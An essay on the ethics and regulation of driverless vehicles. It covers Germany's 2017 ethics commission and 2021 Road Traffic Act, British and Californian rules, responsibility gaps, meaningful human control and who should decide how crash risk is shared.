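The transport ministry (BMVI) appointed the commission, which first met in September 2016 and published its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included professors of law, philosophy and engineering, a Catholic bishop, the president of Germany's largest automobile club, the head of the consumer federation, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, but nobody from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

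The commission agreed on 20 rules. Under these, a state may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers should design vehicles so that dilemmas don't arise, for instance by making them drive defensively or limiting where they operate. If harm is unavoidable, protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property. The commission recognised that this priority could lead to bad outcomes, since "damage to property" might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a city. The commission kept the rule because software could follow it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

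The ninth rule of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This conflicts with the preference of Moral Machine visitors for sparing the young. The rule also forbids "offsetting" victims, or sacrificing one person to save several others. On this point the commission followed a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court against a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere instruments for saving other people.

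The rule adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciles the two on the grounds that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, much as nobody knows in advance which few people a vaccine will harm. Programming cars to hit as few people as possible could then be in everyone's interest, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

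That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a country has 30 emergencies a year in which a vehicle will kill two people in the road unless it swerves and kills one person on the pavement. If the vehicles never swerve, 60 people die, and if they always swerve, 30 die. Swerving halves the risk for people who are equally likely to be in any of the three positions. But it adds a risk for someone who waits at the bus stop every morning and never crosses the road there, so the vaccine argument works only among people who are regularly in both places.

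The commission could not fully agree on one case, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the vehicle can save only some of them. Its report treats it as reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but recommends further study. The commission also held that nobody has a duty to die for others, so a vehicle need not always put its passenger last. However, it held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are uninvolved. These two principles are hard to apply together when the vehicle can only hit a wall or a person on the pavement.

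### What the law took over

In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act followed four years later. The Act, published in its current form in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), allows driverless vehicles to operate in areas that the authorities have approved.

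Each vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system, for which the Act sets three requirements:

- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give them any further weighting by personal characteristics.

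In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government says that these provisions are meant to reflect the commission's findings. It explains that it chose a short, general rule as a framework for programmers because no legislature could list every dilemma. But the provisions leave out the commission's most distinctive conclusions, the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people.

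### Two children, an old man and a parked van

Suppose an empty driverless shuttle rounds a bend and cannot stop in time to avoid two children in the road. It can stay on course and hit them, swerve right and hit an 80-year-old man at a bus stop, or swerve left into an empty parked van.

In this version, the Act requires the shuttle to hit the van, whatever the van and its contents are worth, because human life has priority over property.

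Now suppose the shuttle is already too close to reach the van. It must ignore the ages of the two children in the road and the old man. But the number of people on each side is not a personal characteristic, so the Act neither requires nor forbids saving the larger group. Its wording seems to allow a maker to program the shuttle either to hit as few people as possible or never to leave its lane to hit someone who was safe.

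The constitution may limit the choice. In its reasons, the government says that any rule for dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, and on the commission's reading, swerving would wrongly sacrifice the man at the bus stop. If the shuttle were instead sliding on ice towards all three people and could steer away from only some of them, this is the kind of case on which the commission could not agree.

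The Act also has no rule for how to treat probabilities. If staying on course carries a 30% chance of killing each of the two children and swerving carries a 50% chance of killing the man, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 for staying on course and 0.5 for swerving. A maker could choose swerving because it lowers expected deaths, or staying on course because it lowers the highest risk to any one person.

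The ban on using personal characteristics does not extend to ordinary driving. German traffic rules require drivers to take special care around children and older people, particularly by slowing down, and the Act requires driverless vehicles to obey those rules. The shuttle therefore has to recognise a child in order to slow down, and then disregard the child's age if a crash becomes unavoidable. This is defensible because slowing down for a child puts others at little disadvantage, but a maker cannot comply simply by making software that ignores age.

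A planner can probably allow for a crash hurting a cyclist more than a driver, because riding a bicycle isn't among the characteristics the bill gives as examples. It is less clear whether it could allow for an old man's brittle bones, because physical constitution is on the list. The Munich planner's harm formula leaves out age, which avoids the problem.

### The technical supervisor

Every driverless vehicle in Germany must have a *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervisor), a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor may work from a distant control centre. The government explained that international road traffic agreements require someone, inside or outside the vehicle, to be able to deactivate it.

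The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly and may be responsible for several vehicles. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to assess it. One of the government's examples is a traffic light stuck on red. The supervisor may approve driving through it only if the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre won't endanger traffic.

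The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre if the vehicle is stuck for another reason. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and stop instead if it would endanger people. The law also requires the vehicle to recognise the limits of its own system, which is a basic form of self-recognition. If a sudden disturbance occurs while driving, the vehicle must handle it on its own, because this is outside the supervisor's role. This suits remote assistance, where signal delays limit how quickly a supervisor can respond.

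These safeguards would not necessarily have prevented the error in Austin, because the vehicle's check could have started from the remote worker's mistaken report.

The keeper and the manufacturer also have duties. The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking, offer training and declare that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. According to the bill's explanation, a keeper who delegates supervision will normally be liable for the supervisor's mistakes. The bill also required the keeper to insure the supervisor.

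The supervisor must be a natural person, not a company. The government worried that an institution's internal organisation could interfere with the supervisor's duties. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the law should let a company hold the role, with clear tasks for its staff. It argues that this would make large fleets easier to run.

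Naming a supervisor ensures that a particular person has the duty to respond, but the company decides how many vehicles that person handles, what the screen shows and how long a shift lasts. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so after a death the supervisor may be the most visible candidate for prosecution, even if the keeper's insurer pays the damages. The company could share the formal role with the named supervisor, so that the party with most of the control also has the duty.

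The law has not yet led to large-scale driverless traffic. In December 2026 the government itself gave a sobering assessment of autonomous driving in Germany, according to *Verkehrsministerium sieht erhebliche Hürden für autonomes Fahren* (2026).

### Britain: the company in the driver's place

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts with who should be responsible for the driving. A vehicle can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must answer to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

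Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person in the driving seat who can take control when the software asks. While the software is driving, the Act protects this person from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and become responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for a takeover runs out.

German law is less lenient toward the person in the driving seat, who is still legally the driver at Level 3. They may turn away from the road but must remain alert enough to take over immediately, either when the system issues a request or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used properly. The duty to notice such circumstances is likely to cause trouble in court, because a driver who was allowed to look away may later have to explain why they missed something obvious. Under the British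 scheme, responsibility depends mainly on the takeover request, so the scheme relies more heavily on the software issuing that request in time.

The British Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company can therefore be prosecuted for decisions that a case against the person in the seat would not cover.

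The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions need detailed regulations before they can work. In June 2025 the government announced that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and that pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, no one in a British driving seat can yet rely on the new immunity. Under a 2018 law, insurers must already pay the victims of crashes caused by listed self-driving vehicles, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

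### California: a notice to the manufacturer

Traffic police usually ticket the driver, but some automated vehicles have no driver. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, an officer can issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle commits a moving violation. The company thus answers for a single illegal turn, even if nobody was hurt and no federal agency finds a defect.

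The notice is useful mainly because the DMV can then limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its vehicles operate. For a large company, losing access to a city would matter far more than the $300 tickets Waymo received in Austin. The rules also require more data on system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and miles travelled, which would let the DMV compare the number of violations with the distance driven.

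California now sets training, permit and licence requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The licence rules matter to Waymo because it has remote workers in the Philippines. Manufacturers must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Some of the rules applied immediately, and others take effect in stages.

Federal law in the United States adds a duty to recall defective vehicles, so Waymo itself had to file recalls over school buses and closed lanes. It leaves most questions about traffic offences and compensation to the states. In November 2026, California's DMV and the federal recall system were therefore separately holding Waymo responsible for the same closed lanes.

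### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome if that person had some control over it and knew, or could have known, what might happen. With a machine that learns, the developer may be unable to predict its behaviour and the user may be unable to control it. If the machine causes harm, there may be nobody who meets both conditions.

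The Ethical Decision Head shows how this could arise. The trained policy never swerved left, but no one seems to have chosen that. The two raters had no control over how the training used their answers. The researchers had that control but did not expect the result. If a vehicle on the road had run this policy and hit someone by failing to swerve left, neither group would have met both conditions for that failure.

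A company that put such a policy on the road would still have made a choice. It could have counted the left turns in testing, and because it was responsible for finding out, not knowing is a poor excuse. Much of the apparent gap in responsibility disappears if we consider the decision to release the software rather than only the last second.

The gap between knowing about a problem and being able to control it tends to close with time. The engineers whose update led Waymo's vehicles to pass school buses may not have foreseen that result. By late November 2025, the company knew of the violations in Austin and could have paused its service at school times. From then on, the company had both knowledge and control, though perhaps no single employee did.

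Philosophers disagree about how serious the remaining gap is. John Danaher argues that people want to punish someone for a serious harm and may punish an unsuitable person when no suitable one exists. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes a similar danger. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no special gap for technology, because people can adapt the ways they hold one another responsible. Tigard is more persuasive about companies that can answer questions and change their products than about the wish to find one guilty individual. If many people each made a small mistake that was reasonable at the time, it would be unjust to single one of them out just because the public wants a culprit.

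### Meaningful human control

One proposed remedy is "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners brought into debates about autonomous weapons around 2013. Such control requires more than having a person press a button. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a philosophical account with two conditions.

They call the first condition tracking, which means that the system's behaviour should respond to the reasons that matter to people and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, a vehicle should wait for a school bus because children may be crossing, and should move on when the bus driver signals that they are not. Waymo's vehicles failed this condition in autumn 2025 when they drove past school buses to keep out of their way.

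The second is tracing, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A company can't meet this requirement by hiring someone who doesn't know how the software fails.

On this account, a driverless vehicle could be under meaningful human control if its behaviour reflects the right reasons and an informed person answers for it. A test car could fail to meet these conditions even if a safety driver's hands are just above the wheel. The account's main strength is that it doesn't require anyone to be steering, since remote workers and tired supervisors often can't intervene in time.

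The tracking condition is hard to apply, though, because it doesn't settle whose reasons count. A passenger wants to arrive on time, a cyclist wants more room and a city wants traffic to move. A vehicle that passes the cyclist closely is responding to the passenger's reasons. Anyone who says it should have responded to the cyclist's reasons must already have decided how to share the risk, which was the original problem.

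Tracing has a different weakness, which is that a company can appoint a trained person and record their name but still give them too little time or information. The German supervisor's role is more than nominal, because the law requires vehicles to supply data and leave enough time, and requires manufacturers to offer training. But the Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The bill only requires that someone overseeing several vehicles be able to carry out their duties for each.

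More human involvement can make outcomes worse. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's requests for human confirmation created a queue that blocked streets. A regulator that wants meaningful human control should therefore test how often people catch errors and how often they add them, rather than count the decisions they approve.

### Paying, blaming and explaining

After a crash, the question "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. A court may need to know who must pay. A victim's family may want to know who did wrong. The public may want an explanation and a change, even if no one did anything wrong.

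German law makes it fairly easy to find someone to pay. The keeper of a motor vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, even when not at fault. The 2021 bill extended this liability to driverless vehicles too slow for the ordinary rule, such as shuttles with a top speed of 20 km/h. A new EU directive on product liability makes it easier to pass the cost to the manufacturer. It treats software as a product, covers defects that come from updates under the manufacturer's control, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

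Liability of this kind doesn't depend on blame. The ethics commission compared automated driving to an airbag that inflates wrongly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the commission would not hold the manufacturer liable if the manufacturer had done everything it reasonably could to prevent it. The keeper's insurer might still have to pay. Similarly, in the commission's account, a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, because a court can consider the fear and confusion of the moment.

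These questions need different records.

| Purpose | What it has to establish | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Who had which duty, and what caused the harm | Keeper, software version, speed, whether the software was driving, commands from outside |
| Moral blame | Who could reasonably have acted differently | What each person saw and knew, how long they had, their workload, earlier warnings |
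| Explanation | Why the vehicle acted as it did, and what will change | Objects detected, paths considered, risk estimates, weights and who approved them |

The German Act requires keepers to store 13 types of data when a supervisor intervenes, and in crashes, near misses, unplanned lane changes and breakdowns. The data include position, speed, signal delay, the software version, the time of each manoeuvre the supervisor approved, and commands from outside the vehicle. An injured cyclist can demand the data from the keeper if they are necessary for a claim. This is better than relying on a company's press statement, but the records are still held by the keeper, whom the cyclist may be suing.

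The list is much better for liability than for the other purposes. The listed data would show when a supervisor approved a manoeuvre and how slow the connection was. The list doesn't expressly include what was on the supervisor's screen, how many other requests were waiting, which paths the planner rejected or what risk it assigned to each person. A court could therefore learn that the shuttle swerved right without learning how the planner weighed the risk to the man at the bus stop. The simplest improvement would be to add the planner's estimates from the last few seconds and what the supervisor saw on the screen.

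### Who should decide

The German Act leaves out numbers and probabilities, so manufacturers have to settle them. They know best what their sensors can detect and what their software can calculate. They also want to sell vehicles, and the American surveys found that people would rather buy a car that protects its passengers. The Act requires manufacturers to give the authorities a risk assessment, but not to publish the weights. The commission had wanted programming guidance to be public and reviewed by an independent body.

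Experts can identify consequences that most people would miss, such as the extra harm the Munich planner caused when it considered only the worst possible crash. But expertise didn't settle the commission's hardest question. The commission's membership also mattered, because two carmakers had seats while the people most exposed to cars had no organisation of their own on it.

Citizens bear the risks, so they have a strong claim to be heard, but forced-choice surveys like the Moral Machine are a poor way to hear them. It would be better to show a panel of citizens how a proposed rule changes the risk to each group over a year of driving, then let them question experts and revise their answers. The panel should not be able to lift the ban on weighing personal characteristics, because even a well-informed majority should not be able to vote away a minority's protection.

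In *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) propose dividing decisions among governments, manufacturers and buyers. They doubt that any single theory is sufficient. In one example, a beam falls in front of a car, which can hit it and kill the passenger or swerve into one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. If every car did this, people would have a reason to ride without helmets. So a rule can reduce harm in one crash but increase it over time, and a government is better placed than a buyer to notice this.

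Arfini and colleagues would still give buyers some choice, partly because people may reject cars that could sacrifice them without their consent. The commission was similarly concerned that if a car had to drive off a cliff to avoid children, a programmer would be deciding to sacrifice someone else's life, whereas a human driver could choose to give up their own. These concerns support letting passengers accept more risk for themselves, but not letting them shift risk onto a cyclist. Even a setting that puts more risk on the passengers is doubtful if one of them is a child.

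Legislatures have the best claim to decide how risk may be shared among strangers, because they can bind every manufacturer at once and voters can remove them. They are slow and know little about software, so they need experts to set out the options and citizens to judge whether the results are acceptable. They should leave estimates of probability and injury to engineers, who can revise those estimates as evidence comes in. But parliament should decide in the Act whether a vehicle may swerve into one person to save two, even if the answer is unpopular.

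Germany may soon have an opportunity to do this. In December 2026, transport minister Steffen Bilger presented a paper on the next steps for autonomous driving (*Verkehrsministerium will autonomes Fahren ermöglichen*, 2026). The Act also provides for a further evaluation by 2030 if one is needed.
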